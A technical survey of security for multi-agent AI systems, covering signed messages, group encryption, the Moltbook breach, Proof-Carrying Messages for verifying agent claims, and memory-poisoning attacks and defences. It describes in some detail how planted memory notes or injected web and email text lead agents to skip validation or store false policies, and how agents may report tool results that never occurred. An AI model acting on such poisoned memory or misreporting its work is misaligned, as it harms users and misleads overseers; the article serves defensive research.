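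The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a standard for shopping through agents, uses this method. UCP's *Message Signatures* describes protections against impersonation, tampering, replay and the reuse of a signed request at another address. UCP hashes the body's raw bytes, so the two sides don't need a canonical encoding. For replay protection, *Message Signatures* relies on an idempotency key, an identifier that A would repeat each time it asked for the same refund.

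An HTTP signature belongs to one request. If a gateway puts the body in a queue and discards the headers, B can no longer verify the signature. Ghosh's scheme puts the signature inside the message, so it stays with the message in the queue.

### Who can read a group channel

Signing a message doesn't hide its contents, so a router that delivers messages to a group of agents may be able to read them. Messaging Layer Security (MLS), an IETF standard from 2023 (RFC 9420), encrypts messages so that only the group's members can read them. The members share a secret and derive their message keys from it. Whenever a member joins or leaves, the group switches to a new secret.

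Sending the new secret to each member separately would take n − 1 encryptions in a group of n. MLS usually needs fewer because it arranges the members as the leaves of a binary tree. Each branching point can have a key pair, and only the members below it know the private key. To remove agent C, another member discards the keys C knew and creates new ones along its own path to the top of the tree. It encrypts the new keys for the branches beside that path, leaving C out. In a full tree this takes about log₂ n encryptions, or ten for 1,000 agents, although recent removals can raise the number. C can't work out the new secret, so it can't read later messages, but it can keep everything it read before.

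The removal works only if the other members learn about it. An agent that misses the update can't read new messages and keeps encrypting its own with the old keys, so C can read any of those messages it gets hold of. Chapman doesn't specify how to repair a group that splits this way, and tells developers to close the session and start a new one.

Removing C from the channel doesn't cancel its other permissions. If C has a token for refunds, the company must revoke that token separately. MLS also keeps the company's own monitoring software from reading the messages unless that software is a member of the channel. Anyone who can observe the network traffic can still see which agents are communicating, when, and how large their messages are.

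Some agent messaging systems use MLS. One is SLIM, and AGNTCY (2026) announced version 1 of it in February. *Secure Low-Latency Interactive Messaging (SLIM)* (Muscariello, Papalini and colleagues, 2026) describes how it carries A2A and MCP traffic, with a moderator who invites and removes members. But MLS is optional in SLIM, and without it the routing nodes can read the messages.

Chapman's software also uses MLS and runs on a small public network. Only a group's host should be able to add or remove members, but the software identifies the host by a name on the outside of the message, and another member could fake that name. Chapman recommends, but doesn't require, checking which member made the change.

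### Impersonation on Moltbook

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that went viral in early 2026, let anyone on the internet impersonate its users. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* describes how the company's security researchers browsed the site like ordinary visitors and within minutes found a database key in the code that the site sends to every browser. Publishing this kind of key is safe if the database has rules limiting what each visitor can reach. Moltbook had no such rules, so anyone could read and change its data.

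The database contained API tokens for 1.5 million agents, and anyone with an agent's token could post and send messages as that agent. An attacker could also edit posts without a token, which Wiz confirmed by changing a live post. Moltbook's first fix stopped outsiders from reading the tokens but still let them edit posts. Moltbook finished the repairs a little over three hours after Wiz first contacted it on 31 January. Wiz didn't report finding any attacker who had used these flaws.

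Signatures could have prevented much of the impersonation. If each agent had signed its posts with a key kept outside Moltbook's database, a thief with only the agent's token couldn't have written a new post that passed verification, and an edited post would have failed too. Readers would have needed to check the signatures and get the agents' public keys from outside the database, because an attacker who could edit the database could have replaced a key along with a post.

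Signatures wouldn't have hidden the 35,000 email addresses or the 4,060 private conversations, some of which contained OpenAI API keys. End-to-end encryption could have protected the conversations. Signatures also wouldn't have shown that an AI wrote a post, because a person can create a signing key as easily as an agent can. Wiz found only about 17,000 human owners behind the 1.5 million agents, and Moltbook had no way to tell an agent from a person running a script.

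## Attaching independent evidence to an agent's claims

B can verify that A sent the refund request and that nobody has changed it, but it still has only A's word that Alice approved the refund. Ghosh's Proof-Carrying Messages (PCM) lets A attach evidence that A didn't write. The name comes from proof-carrying code, a 1990s technique in which the supplier of a program also supplies a proof that it is safe, so the person running it has to trust only a small proof checker. In PCM, the evidence is a set of log records, and B has to trust the signer that keeps the log.

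### Recording what an agent does

A asks the signer for permission before every tool call. The signer allows the call, flags it, refuses it or refers it to a person, and records its decision in an append-only log that A cannot write to. A can then run the tool and report the result itself. For important calls, the company can have a separate program, the executor, run the tool and report the result over its own authenticated connection. The signer marks each result according to who reported it. A can write "reported by the executor" in its own report, but B ignores that text and reads only the signer's mark.

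Suppose the executor has run the tests for the refund code, and A wants to tell B that they passed. A asks the signer for the records of that call. Each record comes with an inclusion proof, the short list of hashes that links it to the log's root. A also gets a checkpoint, a signed statement of the log's size and root. A attaches all this to its claim, and the signer signs the whole message. B hashes each record, combines that hash with the ones in the proof and checks that the result matches the root in the checkpoint. It can do this offline. B also checks that the records come from the session that sent the message, because otherwise A could pass off another agent's test results as its own.

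The log doesn't contain the arguments of A's calls. For each call, the signer stores

c = HMAC(s, hash of the tool's name and arguments)

where s is a random value that it gives only to A. If A reveals s and the arguments of one call, B can recompute c and confirm them, while the arguments of every other call stay hidden.

A has to wait about a second for a checkpoint that includes its latest records. A message with one claim is typically 4 to 6 KB, and B can verify it in about a millisecond.

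### Proven, unproven or failed

B marks each claim as proven, unproven or failed. A claim is proven if a record written by someone other than A establishes it. It is unproven if A attached no evidence, or if B can't tell whether the evidence matches. It fails if the evidence contradicts it or doesn't pass verification. B rejects the whole message if any claim fails. B can still read a message with an unproven claim, as long as it treats the claim as A's word.

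An agent's own reports never prove a claim, however many it attaches. If the agent ran the tests itself and reported a pass, the claim "the tests passed" is still unproven. This rule helps even without an attacker, because language models sometimes output tool results that no tool returned.

PCM's first version covers only four kinds of claim:

| Claim | What proves it | What isn't enough |
| --- | --- | --- |
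| These tests passed | The executor ran exactly this command and it succeeded | A's own report of a pass |
| This person approved | Three linked records, explained below | The person's answer alone |
| I reached this website | A network monitor recorded a connection, or the executor fetched a page | An attempt to connect |
| I wrote this file | The executor wrote a file with this path and these contents | A write to a path that might be the same file |

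"The parcel never arrived" isn't on the list, so PCM can't help B with that one.

The command `pytest || true` reports success whether or not the tests pass, so even an accurate record of it doesn't show that they passed. B fails any claim that uses such a command, with or without evidence. Otherwise A could get the claim marked unproven instead of failed just by leaving the evidence out.

### "Alice approved this refund"

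Suppose A attaches a single record in which Alice answers "approve" to a call named "refund-81-approved". The record is genuine, but A names its own calls. A could have given that name to a request to read a file, and Alice could have approved the request because it looked harmless. An early draft of PCM would have marked A's claim as proven.

B now needs three records that refer to one another. In Ghosh's worked example, with shortened identifiers, they are:

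```
approval           call grant-1, person alice, answer approve,
                   approval apr-afa8
approval.request   approval apr-afa8, decision dec-76e1
policy.decision    decision dec-76e1, call grant-1, tool pcm.grant
```

B starts with Alice's answer and follows "apr-afa8" to the question the signer asked, then follows "dec-76e1" to the call the question was about. In that call, A used the tool pcm.grant to request a permission. If A had really asked to read a file, the third record would show it. The claim fails if any of the three records is missing, since A could have included them all.

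These records establish what Alice approved, which may differ from what A is now requesting. In an early run of Ghosh's benchmark, PCM accepted a request for $50 based on an approval for $5. Ghosh then added a check called "covers". If Alice approved a permission, it must be the one attached to the message, and the request must be within its limits. If she approved a single action, the tool and every argument must match the request exactly. A's request for $120 on order 81 passes because Alice approved a permission for up to $200 on that order.

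An exact match can still cover too much. If Alice approves one refund of $120 on order 81, the approval also covers a second request for the same amount on the same order. Ghosh recommends including an identifier unique to the request, or using a permission that expires.

### Two readings of one address

B can also draw a false conclusion from a genuine record if two programs interpret it differently. In one test, the executor fetched http://0127.0.0.1/ on a Mac. macOS read 0127 as 127 and connected to the machine it was running on. PCM's rules interpreted 0127 as 87 because they followed an older convention in which a leading zero marks a base-8 number. A could therefore prove that it had reached 87.0.0.1, an address it had never contacted.

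Ghosh fixed this by accepting numeric addresses of this kind only as four ordinary decimal numbers without leading zeros. If A's evidence contains any other spelling, the verifier treats the claim as unproven and explains how to write the address. Some honest claims go unproven as a result, but every program reads the accepted addresses the same way.

### The benchmark

Ghosh tested PCM on 926 messages from real runs of the signer. In these runs, programs ran test suites, fetched pages and wrote files, and configured identities answered approval requests. A script labelled each message according to what had happened. It classed 712 as lies of 16 kinds, including invented events, altered records, expired permissions and replays.

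Ghosh also modelled six deployed protocols: A2A with signed Agent Cards; HTTP signatures; uAgents, which signs messages between agents; SCITT, an IETF framework for logging signed statements; and AP2 and Mastercard's Verifiable Intent, which are both for authorizing purchases.

| What the receiver checks | Lies accepted (of 712) | Honest messages accepted (of 83) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain A2A | 712 | 83 |
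| A2A with signed Agent Cards | 712 | 83 |
| uAgents | 702 | 83 |
| HTTP signatures with replay checks | 682 | 83 |
| SCITT | 550 | 83 |
| Verifiable Intent | 509 | 67 |
| AP2 | 504 | 67 |
| AP2, SCITT and HTTP signatures together | 365 | 67 |
| PCM | 10 | 69 |

PCM rejected 626 of the lies and marked another 76 as unproven. The three-protocol combination accepted 51.3% of the lies, mainly because none of the three has a rule tying a claim to a record of the event. With SCITT, for example, B can confirm that a record is in the log, but A can attach a genuine record of one event to a claim about a different event.

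The comparison is lopsided, because Ghosh designed the protocol, the lies and the models of its rivals. The models follow the rivals' specifications rather than running their software. Plain A2A checks nothing in this test, so its score was certain in advance. AP2 is meant to show that somebody authorized a purchase, but 450 of the lies were about tests, websites and files. On the other hand, the models of AP2 and Verifiable Intent rejected some lies only because the test data lacked values they needed. Ghosh estimates that a faithful count for AP2 would be 553.

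Ghosh also used the benchmark to repair PCM. An earlier version accepted 23 of 687 lies, including the $5 approval and the misread address. Ghosh fixed those faults, added messages to test the fixes and ran the benchmark again. The final figure of 1.4% therefore partly measures how well PCM handles problems its designer had already seen, and lies written by someone else would be a harder test.

PCM missed two of the four targets Ghosh had set beforehand: to accept no lies and to prove at least 99% of honest claims. It proved 76 of 78 honest claims. In the other two, A had reached the website but got a "page not found" reply. The executor recorded this as an error, so PCM rejected two honest messages. It marked another 12 honest messages as unproven because they didn't ask for the "covers" check.

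### Stale evidence and missing records

All ten lies that PCM accepted relied on stale evidence. In five, a test suite passed, then failed after the code changed, and the message cited the earlier pass. In the other five, the sender wrote a file twice and cited the first version. Each claim was true under PCM's definition, because "the tests passed" means only that they passed at some point. Approvals have the same weakness. If Alice approves the refund at 10:00 and changes her mind at 10:05, A can still prove at 10:10 that Alice approved it.

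This is a general limit of inclusion proofs. Valsorda's *Building a Transparent Keyserver* describes an online directory of encryption keys with the same problem. The proof shows that a person's key is in the log, but not that it is their latest one.

B can reduce the risk by refusing old evidence. It should judge its age by the oldest record attached, since A can always add a newer one. If B knows when the code last changed, it can refuse any test result from before then. For a file, B can hash the copy it has.

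Ghosh has designed a stronger fix for a later version. The signer would add to each message the position and hash of the latest record in A's session, and A would have to attach every record from the claimed event up to that point. Each record contains the hash of the one before it, so B would notice a gap. This would add about 1 KB for each record after the claimed event, and it would still miss changes made in other sessions.

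Because A chooses which records to attach, the current version also can't prove that something didn't happen. A can prove that Alice approved the refund, but not that no other manager refused it. Even the whole log would omit any action that A took without asking the signer. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) recommends testing a log's completeness against a record that the agent doesn't write. For refunds, the company could compare the signer's log with its payment provider's statement. A refund that appears only on the statement would have bypassed the signer.

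### If the executor or signer is wrong

PCM assumes that the executor correctly reports what it ran. B uses the tool's recorded name to decide whether a call could have been a test run. If the executor recorded a web request under the name "Bash", normally a tool for running commands, B could count a successful request as a passing test. Ghosh's specification forbids this, but B has to trust the executor to comply.

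An honest executor can also run a worthless test. For example, `go test -run NONE` selects no tests and reports success. A may also have edited the configuration files in the directory where the tests run. B should have its own list of acceptable commands, although the list won't protect B from the edited files.

An attacker with the signer's key could do far more damage, because PCM uses the same key for checkpoints, messages and permissions. Once the company discovers a leak, B has to stop trusting the key and treat everything it has accepted since the leak as unverified. Ghosh plans to use a separate key for messages and permissions.

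### How witnesses expose a second history

A dishonest log operator could keep two versions of the log and show B one in which Alice approved the refund and the auditors one without the approval. Both versions would have valid signatures and working inclusion proofs, and B would have no reason to suspect a second version.

Witnesses are independent services that make this difficult. A witness stores the last checkpoint it approved for each log. When the log grows, the operator sends the witness the new checkpoint with a consistency proof, a short list of hashes showing that the new tree contains the whole of the old one. The witness checks the proof and adds its own signature, called a cosignature. If the operator later asks the same witness to cosign the other version, the operator can't produce a valid proof, because neither version extends the other.

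*tlog cosignature*, the specification that PCM uses, defines a cosignature as a witness's statement that the checkpoint was the largest consistent one it had seen for that log at a given time. A 2022 discussion on the mailing list of Sigsum, a transparency-log project, points out that one cosignature establishes little. When a witness first cosigns a log, it has no earlier checkpoint to compare against, and its later cosignatures show only that nobody has presented a second version of the log to that witness.

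B should therefore require cosignatures from several witnesses. If it requires q out of n, the operator needs q cosignatures for each version, and the two groups of witnesses must overlap whenever 2q > n. With two out of three, at least one witness would have to cosign both versions, but with three out of ten, the groups could be separate. Valsorda's remedy in that case is to show cosignatures from at least eight of the ten to the people who monitor the log, because any eight must include one of the three that B relied on.

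The shared witness also has to be honest. Valsorda's directory requires cosignatures from two of three witnesses, but Valsorda's organization runs both the log and one of the witnesses. That organization could in principle cosign both versions of the log and get the second cosignature for each from a different outside witness.

Witnesses don't check whether a log's entries are true, as Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* explains. They are optional in PCM, and they cosign only checkpoints, so they wouldn't notice a thief using the signer's key to forge messages or permissions. Some public witnesses also aren't ready for production use. Transparency.dev lists development and staging witnesses run by a team at Google, but describes the team's production witness as still in preparation.

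### Receipts from the service that did the work

If A and B belong to different companies, B may not want to rely on a signer that A's company runs. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes that the service an agent calls should sign the record. When A looks up order 81, for example, the order service would sign a receipt containing hashes of the request and the answer. It would encrypt the receipt for A's owner and publish it in a witnessed public log. The owner's encryption key is part of the signed token that A presents, so A can't divert the receipt.

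A's company can't forge these receipts because it doesn't have the service's key. It could still collude with the service, and a call that A never makes leaves no receipt. Figuera also admits that services currently have no incentive to issue receipts. PCM doesn't need the services to cooperate, and it produces evidence for the agent receiving the message, whereas only the owner can decrypt one of Figuera's receipts.

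*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) describes a simpler way to catch a model that invents tool calls. The program that runs the tools issues a receipt for each call, with an HMAC made from a key the model can't access. But B would need the same key to check a receipt, so it could also forge one.

### Checking memories against what happened

An agent also relies on unsupported claims when it reads its own memory. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam et al., 2026) describes an attack called FARMA, in which an attacker with write access to an agent's memory plants notes about work the agent never did. In a medical example, the attacker forges a note that another system has already validated a source of patient records, then adds notes citing a growing number of supposedly successful earlier imports. None of the notes contains an instruction, but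 the agent concludes from them that it can skip validation.

Karamchandani and colleagues also built a defence, SENTINEL, that looks for suspicious wording and structure. In *Proof-of-Execution Memory*, Rahman and Kim (2026) gave a language model their reproduction of SENTINEL's list of warning signs and asked it to write forgeries that avoided them. The first forgery it wrote worked against GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini.

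Their own defence, PoEM, ignores the wording. Whenever the agent carries out a safety step, the trusted code that runs its actions adds an entry to a separate ledger, with the tag

mᵢ = HMAC(k, action ‖ subject ‖ step number ‖ mᵢ₋₁)

where ‖ joins the fields together and only the trusted code has the key k. Each tag depends on the previous one, so an attacker can't insert or change an entry without the key. When the agent wants to skip validation of source X01, PoEM verifies the chain and looks for an entry recording that validation of X01 really ran. If it finds none, it runs the validation. An attacker could delete the newest entries and leave a valid chain, but the agent would then only repeat work it had already done.

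Rahman and Kim compared six approaches using reworded forgeries:

| Defence | Attack success, GPT-4o | Attack success, GPT-4o-mini | Attack success, Llama 3.1 8B | Legitimate skips allowed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 100% | 99% | 44% | 99–100% |
| SENTINEL (reproduction) | 99% | 99% | 43% | 66–67% |
| Filter for unusual notes | 85% | 85% | 43% | 100% |
| Signed notes | 99% | 99% | 44% | 98–100% |
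| Always repeat the step | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| PoEM | 0% | 0% | 0% | 99–100% |

Signing the notes made almost no difference, because the attacker was using a plugin with permission to write them. PoEM's perfect score follows from its design, since a note can't create a ledger entry. PoEM still let agents skip steps they had actually completed, which is a more informative result. PoEM also blocked three attacks aimed directly at it, including one that relied on a real validation of a different source. A simplified version that didn't check the source let that attack through.

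Karamchandani and colleagues found that SENTINEL raised no false alarms in 326 legitimate traces, but in Rahman and Kim's reproduction it blocked a third of legitimate skips in the main test and half in another. Rahman and Kim wrote their genuine notes in three styles, one deliberately resembling a forgery, and SENTINEL discarded the notes in that style. The false-alarm rate therefore depends heavily on how often real agents write notes that resemble forgeries.

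Rahman and Kim also conclude that the attack gets more effective as models improve, because better models are more likely to grasp what a subtle note implies. The evidence for this trend is weak because it comes from only three models, all from 2024. Even so, training a model to resist injected instructions might not help much against this attack, because the forged notes contain no instructions.

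PoEM protects only the decisions that developers connect to it, and an attacker who gets the key or can trigger the trusted code can create false entries. It also has a problem with stale evidence similar to PCM's. Once the agent has validated a source, the ledger lets it skip validating that source indefinitely, even if the data has changed, so developers need to set an expiry date or require revalidation after a change.

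## Signing and restricting entries in shared memory

Letta's *Shared memory* describes a commercial product that lets a company attach one repository of files to several agents. Suppose the shop keeps its refund rules in a repository like this. Agent A writes "Support agents can refund up to $200 without a manager", and agent B reads the entry a month later. A's session has ended by then, so B has to rely on whatever the repository recorded.

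### Tagging an entry when an agent writes it

Sharma (2026), in *SMSR*, proposes sending every write through a signing service, which adds a tag:

t = HMAC(K, content ‖ session ID ‖ timestamp)

Only the service has the key K. When B searches the memory, the system discards every entry without a valid tag. This check is meant to stop an attacker who can write to the database directly, for example through a misconfigured cloud store, but doesn't have the key.

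Sharma tested the design (Signed Memory with Smoothed Retrieval) on 15 questions about an invented company's policies, using Claude Haiku 4.5 as the agent and a memory holding ten genuine entries. Without a defence, untagged false entries made the agent give the attacker's answer 93–100% of the time. A filter for suspicious keywords and unusual text reduced the rate only to 87–100%. With the tags the rate was zero, which follows from the design because untagged entries never reach the model.

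A tag proves only that an entry came through the service. The service must also check that the writer is allowed to make that kind of entry, which *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* calls write authorization. The shop might let A save notes about orders but let only Alice's own agent change refund rules.

It also matters which fields the tag covers, as it does for messages. Sharma's tag doesn't cover the name of the store, so if two stores use the same key, an attacker can copy a genuine entry from one to the other. The software also has to mark where each field ends. If it just joins them, "the limit is $50" from session 0123 produces the same bytes as "the limit is $500" from session 123, so one tag is valid for both.

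Sharma recommends replacing the key every 30 to 90 days, which invalidates every existing entry. The shop could re-tag the old entries with the new key, but that would also renew any false ones.

### How poison gets in through permitted writes

An attacker may not need access to the database at all, because an agent can write the false entry itself. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, identify four channels through which agents write to long-term memory:

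- **Instructions.** Some text tells the agent to remember something, and the agent stores it as told.
- **A standing policy.** The agent's system prompt tells it to save anything relevant, and the model decides what qualifies.
- **Compaction.** When a conversation ends or gets too long, the agent saves a summary of it.
- **Experience.** The agent turns a task it has completed into a reusable procedure, or skill.

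The attacker only has to put text in a web page, email or file that the agent will read. Dash and colleagues tested six ways of doing this on two agents, OpenClaw and HERMES. They first checked whether the agent stored the attacker's claim, then asked a related question in a new session to see whether the claim affected its behaviour. They report how often claims affected behaviour only for claims that the agent had stored, so the "stored and used" columns below show that rate multiplied by the storage rate.

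| What the attacker's text does | OpenClaw: stored | OpenClaw: stored and used | HERMES: stored | HERMES: stored and used |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tells the agent to remember something | 18.3% | 8.1% | 42.7% | 36.8% |
| Tells it to save something once the user says "yes" | 67.9% | 9.4% | 76.0% | 70.5% |
| Repeats a claim so that it survives summarizing | 45.1% | 5.1% | 85.2% | 59.5% |
| Presents a false fact as ordinary information | 8.3% | 0.5% | 64.5% | 27.2% |
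| Describes a past success that never happened | 31.7% | 3.7% | 73.3% | 26.0% |
| Adds a harmful step to a task that becomes a skill | Not applicable | Not applicable | 58.3% | 36.0% |

HERMES did worse because it saves to memory more freely and loads that memory into the system prompt at the start of every session, while OpenClaw reads its memory only when it runs a search. Both HERMES features help an agent learn from experience, but they also help an attacker.

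All six attacks write to memory through the agent's normal process, so Sharma's service would tag the poisoned entries as genuine. Existing prompt-injection detectors also miss many such attacks. PromptArmor, the best of the four that Dash and colleagues tried, caught 84% of the attacks with obvious signs, such as explicit commands, but only 42.5% of those that looked like ordinary facts or experience. Adapting it to memory attacks didn't help.

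Both agents ran on the same model, GPT-OSS-120B, and a stronger model might store fewer of these claims. In some tests, including those with email and web pages, the researchers put the attacker's text straight into the prompt instead of having the agent fetch it. They did not test memory shared by several users, where one stored claim could do more damage because more agents would read it.

### Whether a filter can work from the text alone

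Sharma offers a proof that no filter of this general kind can guarantee safety. According to the theorem, if a fixed rule accepts or rejects entries based only on their text and the user's question, an attacker can write a harmful entry that the rule accepts.

The theorem is false as written. A filter that rejects every entry never accepts a harmful one, although it also makes the memory useless. The proof covers only rules that accept any text similar enough to the question, which excludes this filter.

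The theorem needs to assume that the filter is useful, meaning that it accepts true entries. Suppose the shop's limit could be either $200 or $500. A useful filter has to accept "the limit is $500" when that is true. Because it checks only the text, it will also accept that entry when the limit is $200. The conclusion that the filter guarantees nothing also depends on assuming that the agent believes whatever entry it gets.

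The repaired argument doesn't apply to a filter that can look up the limit somewhere else, such as in the company's policy database. It also doesn't show that tags are enough, because an authorized writer can get a valid tag for either sentence.

### Outvoting a bad entry

Sharma's second defence is meant for the authorized writer. It tries to keep one bad entry from deciding the answer:

1. The system finds the 20 tagged entries most relevant to the question.
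2. It picks 5 of them at random and has the model answer using only those. It does this five times, with a new random selection each time.
3. A second model judges each answer to be correct, malicious or neither.
4. The system returns an answer that received the most common verdict.

If one of the 20 entries is bad, a run leaves it out with probability

C(19,5) / C(20,5) = 15/20 = 0.75

so each run has a 25% chance of including it. To win a majority, the bad entry has to be in at least three of the five runs, and the probability of that is

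10(0.25)³(0.75)² + 5(0.25)⁴(0.75) + (0.25)⁵ ≈ 0.088 + 0.015 + 0.001 ≈ 0.104

This 10.4% is an upper bound, calculated as if the model gave the attacker's answer every time it saw the bad entry. In 450 trials the attacker succeeded 8.0% of the time, compared with 93–100% when the system used only the tags. Sharma also ran a more realistic attack, in which the agent wrote the bad entry itself after talking to the attacker. The defence cut that attack's success rate from 65.3% to 5.3%.

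The protection weakens quickly as the attacker adds entries. With two bad entries among the 20, the bound is 40.2%, and with three it is 68.4%. The protection also depends on having enough genuine entries. In a store with ten genuine entries and one bad one, the attacker succeeded 37.8% of the time. Sharma suggests limiting how much each user can write and rejecting near-duplicates.

The proof of the bound has a gap. Because there are three possible verdicts, five answers can split 2–2–1, and "malicious" can tie for first with only two votes. If the system broke every such tie in the attacker's favour, the bad entry would need to be in only two runs, and the bound would rise to 36.7%. An easy fix is to return an answer only if at least three runs agree on the verdict, and otherwise tell the user that the memory doesn't settle the question.

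It is less clear how the judge would work in practice. Sharma specified a correct answer and a malicious one for each test question, but a company can't list the attacker's answers in advance. Counting identical wording instead of verdicts doesn't work. When Sharma tried it on one set of answers, the attacker won 93.3% of the time, compared with 13.3% when verdicts were counted, because the malicious answers repeated one claim while the honest ones varied.

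Random selection can also exclude a true entry. If only one of the 20 candidates contains the answer, most runs will usually miss it, so the method suits stores in which several entries support each fact. Sharma found that correct answers to ordinary questions fell from 90% to 85%, but each set-up apparently had 20 questions, so the difference is one answer. The defence also takes ten model calls per question instead of one.

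### Who may read the entry

Neither the tag nor the vote limits who can read an entry. According to *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), current multi-agent systems either share all memory, which leaks private information, or give each agent its own store, which stops agents from learning from one another.

Rezazadeh, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborative Memory*, describe a middle way. Every entry m has a permanent record of the user it came from, its time of creation, the agents that contributed to it, A(m), and the resources they used, R(m). When agent a is working for user u at time t, it can read

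M(u, a, t) = { m : A(m) ⊆ A(u, t) and R(m) ⊆ R(a, t) }

where A(u, t) is the set of agents that u may use and R(a, t) the set of resources that a may use. Suppose A writes an entry about order 81 after consulting the order database and the payment records. Bob may use both A and a marketing agent, but the marketing agent has no access to payment records, so it can't read the entry. If the company gives it that access tomorrow, the entry becomes readable immediately, and if the company withdraws the access, the entry disappears again.

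Rezazadeh and colleagues intend private entries to be visible only to the user they came from. Their formula has no condition for this, so software that implements it has to add one. Otherwise, one user could read another's private entries.

They also use separate policies for writing to private and shared memory. A could save a customer's full complaint in Alice's private memory and a version without names in shared memory. If the shop also uses Sharma's tags, it has to remove the names before tagging the shared version.

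The store should apply these rules before any entries reach the model. *AIM* (2026) does this in the search index, so a search on behalf of one user can't return another user's private entries. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* describes experiments called MemLeak, in which a pooled search returned other users' entries. Splitting the store by user stopped the leak, as did checking each entry's owner during or after the search.

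### Old entries with valid tags

Suppose Alice lowers the refund limit from $200 to $100 and her agent writes a new entry. The old entry still has a valid tag because its content hasn't changed. Many memory systems keep such entries for the record and mark them as outdated.

Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, tested whether five of these systems act on the mark. They loaded each with an old policy that allowed something harmful and a newer policy that banned it. Two of the systems, Graphiti with its default settings and mem0 with one setting changed, returned both policies in every test and ranked the old one first. Nine models were then given only the text of the two policies, with nothing to show which was current, so they had little chance of consistently following the right one. They took the harmful action in 43.1% of 1,620 trials.

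Telling the models to disregard outdated policies reduced the rate only to 37.2%, while removing marked entries from the search results reduced it to zero. This fix is simple, but it works only if the system has marked the right entry. When Shen and colleagues described the policy change in ordinary prose, mem0, langmem and cognee never marked the old policy, and Graphiti did so in four of nine scenarios. Zep marked it in six but doesn't show the mark to applications. It would be safer for Alice's agent to state in the signed part of the new entry which old entry it replaces.

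An attacker who can write to the database could also undo Alice's change by replacing the whole store with last month's backup. Every entry in the backup has a valid tag, so to detect the switch, B needs the latest version number or log root from somewhere the attacker can't reach, such as the log witnesses described earlier. Audit logs need the same kind of outside copy. *aiAuthZ* needs one to expose a rewrite of its whole table, and *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) needs one to show that an attacker has cut off the end of its log.

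The shop may have good reason to restore an old copy itself, for example after finding poisoned entries. *ChronoMem* (Su and colleagues, 2026) records every write as a permanent event and keeps snapshots of the whole memory, so a user can ask in ordinary language to go back to an earlier point. But Monday's snapshot may contain a customer's address that the shop deleted on Tuesday, or let an agent read entries it lost access to on Wednesday. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* therefore defines a correct rollback as the old memory with the deletions made since then and the current access rules applied to it.

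Even a correct rollback of the memory doesn't undo what the agents did in the meantime. If the rollback erases A's record of requesting the refund on order 81, A may request it again. *Always-On Agents* (2026) warns that a restored agent can repeat a payment or reuse an approval. The shop should therefore keep its record of refunds paid outside the memory it rolls back.

### Two agents writing at once

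Signatures also don't determine which of two conflicting entries should be kept. Suppose A and Alice's agent both read version 7 of the refund rules. Alice's agent lowers the limit and saves version 8. A, still working from version 7, corrects a spelling mistake and saves its copy, which restores the old limit. Both agents had permission to write, and both versions have valid tags.

The standard remedy in databases is to include in each write the number of the version it is meant to replace, and to reject the write if that version is no longer the latest. A would then have to read version 8 and make its correction again. If the signature covers the version number, nobody can later present A's edit as a change to version 8.

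This doesn't help when the two agents write separate entries that contradict each other. The survey describes a system called MemGov that checks a group of entries against a list of incompatible pairs, which somebody has to supply. It then returns a compatible set or reports the conflict.

### Deleting from a log that never forgets

A customer may ask the shop to delete a note about her. If the note is in an append-only log, removing it changes the hashes that protect the other entries. *Right to History* (2026) proposes encrypting the entries, with a separate key for each person or organization, and building the tree of hashes from the encrypted text. Destroying the customer's key then makes her entries unreadable but leaves the tree intact. The paper leaves implementing this part to future work.

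*aiAuthZ* similarly erases the encrypted contents of old rows but keeps a hash of the content, so the chain can still be verified. If that is a plain hash, someone could recover a short or predictable note by hashing guesses such as "refund refused, order 81" and comparing the results. Hashing the encrypted text, as *Right to History* suggests, avoids this.

The key must also be impossible to recover. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, the software computes each event's key from a longer-lived one. Deleting only the event's key doesn't make it unrecoverable, because anyone with the longer-lived key can compute it again.

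By then, A may have used the customer's note in a summary. *Forget the Lineage* (Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane, 2026) presents LinEra, a system that links encryption keys so that deleting a source also makes every entry recorded as derived from it unreadable. The entries stay unreadable even to someone who later steals the store and its current keys.

Deleting every memory that depends on a forgotten turn can remove far more than the user intended. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* reports a test on ten long conversations. When a model had written memories that each summarized a whole session, forgetting 1% of the conversation turns erased 73.0% of the memories, because each one depended on every turn the model could see when it wrote the summary. The score on questions about the conversations fell from 27.8 to 13.8. When the model summarized only four turns at a time,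 the same request erased 3.8% of the memories, and the score fell from 31.8 to 30.7. An operator who expects deletion requests should therefore have each summary cover only a few turns.

### When several people share one memory

*GATEMEM* (Ren, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark that tests whether agents respect access rules and deletion requests. It consists of 91 long invented histories set in hospitals, offices, schools and households, with an average of 13 people in each. In one hospital history, a family member is allowed to know a patient's appointment times but not the lab results.

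The agent reads the history in order and answers questions at 2,218 points along the way. It gets the access rules and the verified identity of the person asking. Some questions are legitimate, some ask for information the person may not have, and some try to recover information that a user has asked the agent to forget. The overall score multiplies three rates:

score = useful answers × (1 − access failures) × (1 − forgetting failures)

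These are some of the results for GPT-5.4:

| Setting and method | Useful answers | Access failures | Forgetting failures | Overall score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hospital: whole history in the prompt | 91.4% | 10.4% | 2.3% | 80.1% |
| Hospital: search | 64.8% | 25.0% | 7.9% | 44.7% |
| Hospital: search with access rules | 37.1% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 31.8% |
| Hospital: Mem0 | 38.1% | 28.1% | 5.6% | 25.8% |
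| Office: whole history in the prompt | 89.6% | 33.9% | 4.5% | 56.5% |
| Office: search | 74.0% | 29.8% | 9.5% | 47.0% |
| Office: search with access rules | 76.0% | 19.9% | 6.3% | 57.0% |
| Office: Mem0 | 40.3% | 16.4% | 14.4% | 28.8% |

None of the methods did well on all three measures. Putting the whole history in the prompt usually gave the best overall score, but it used the most tokens and failed a third of the access questions in the office setting. Adding access rules to the search reduced those failures, though in the hospital setting it also prevented many useful answers. Results also depended heavily on the model. With the whole office history in its prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite failed 69.0% of the access questions and 64.9% of the forgetting questions.

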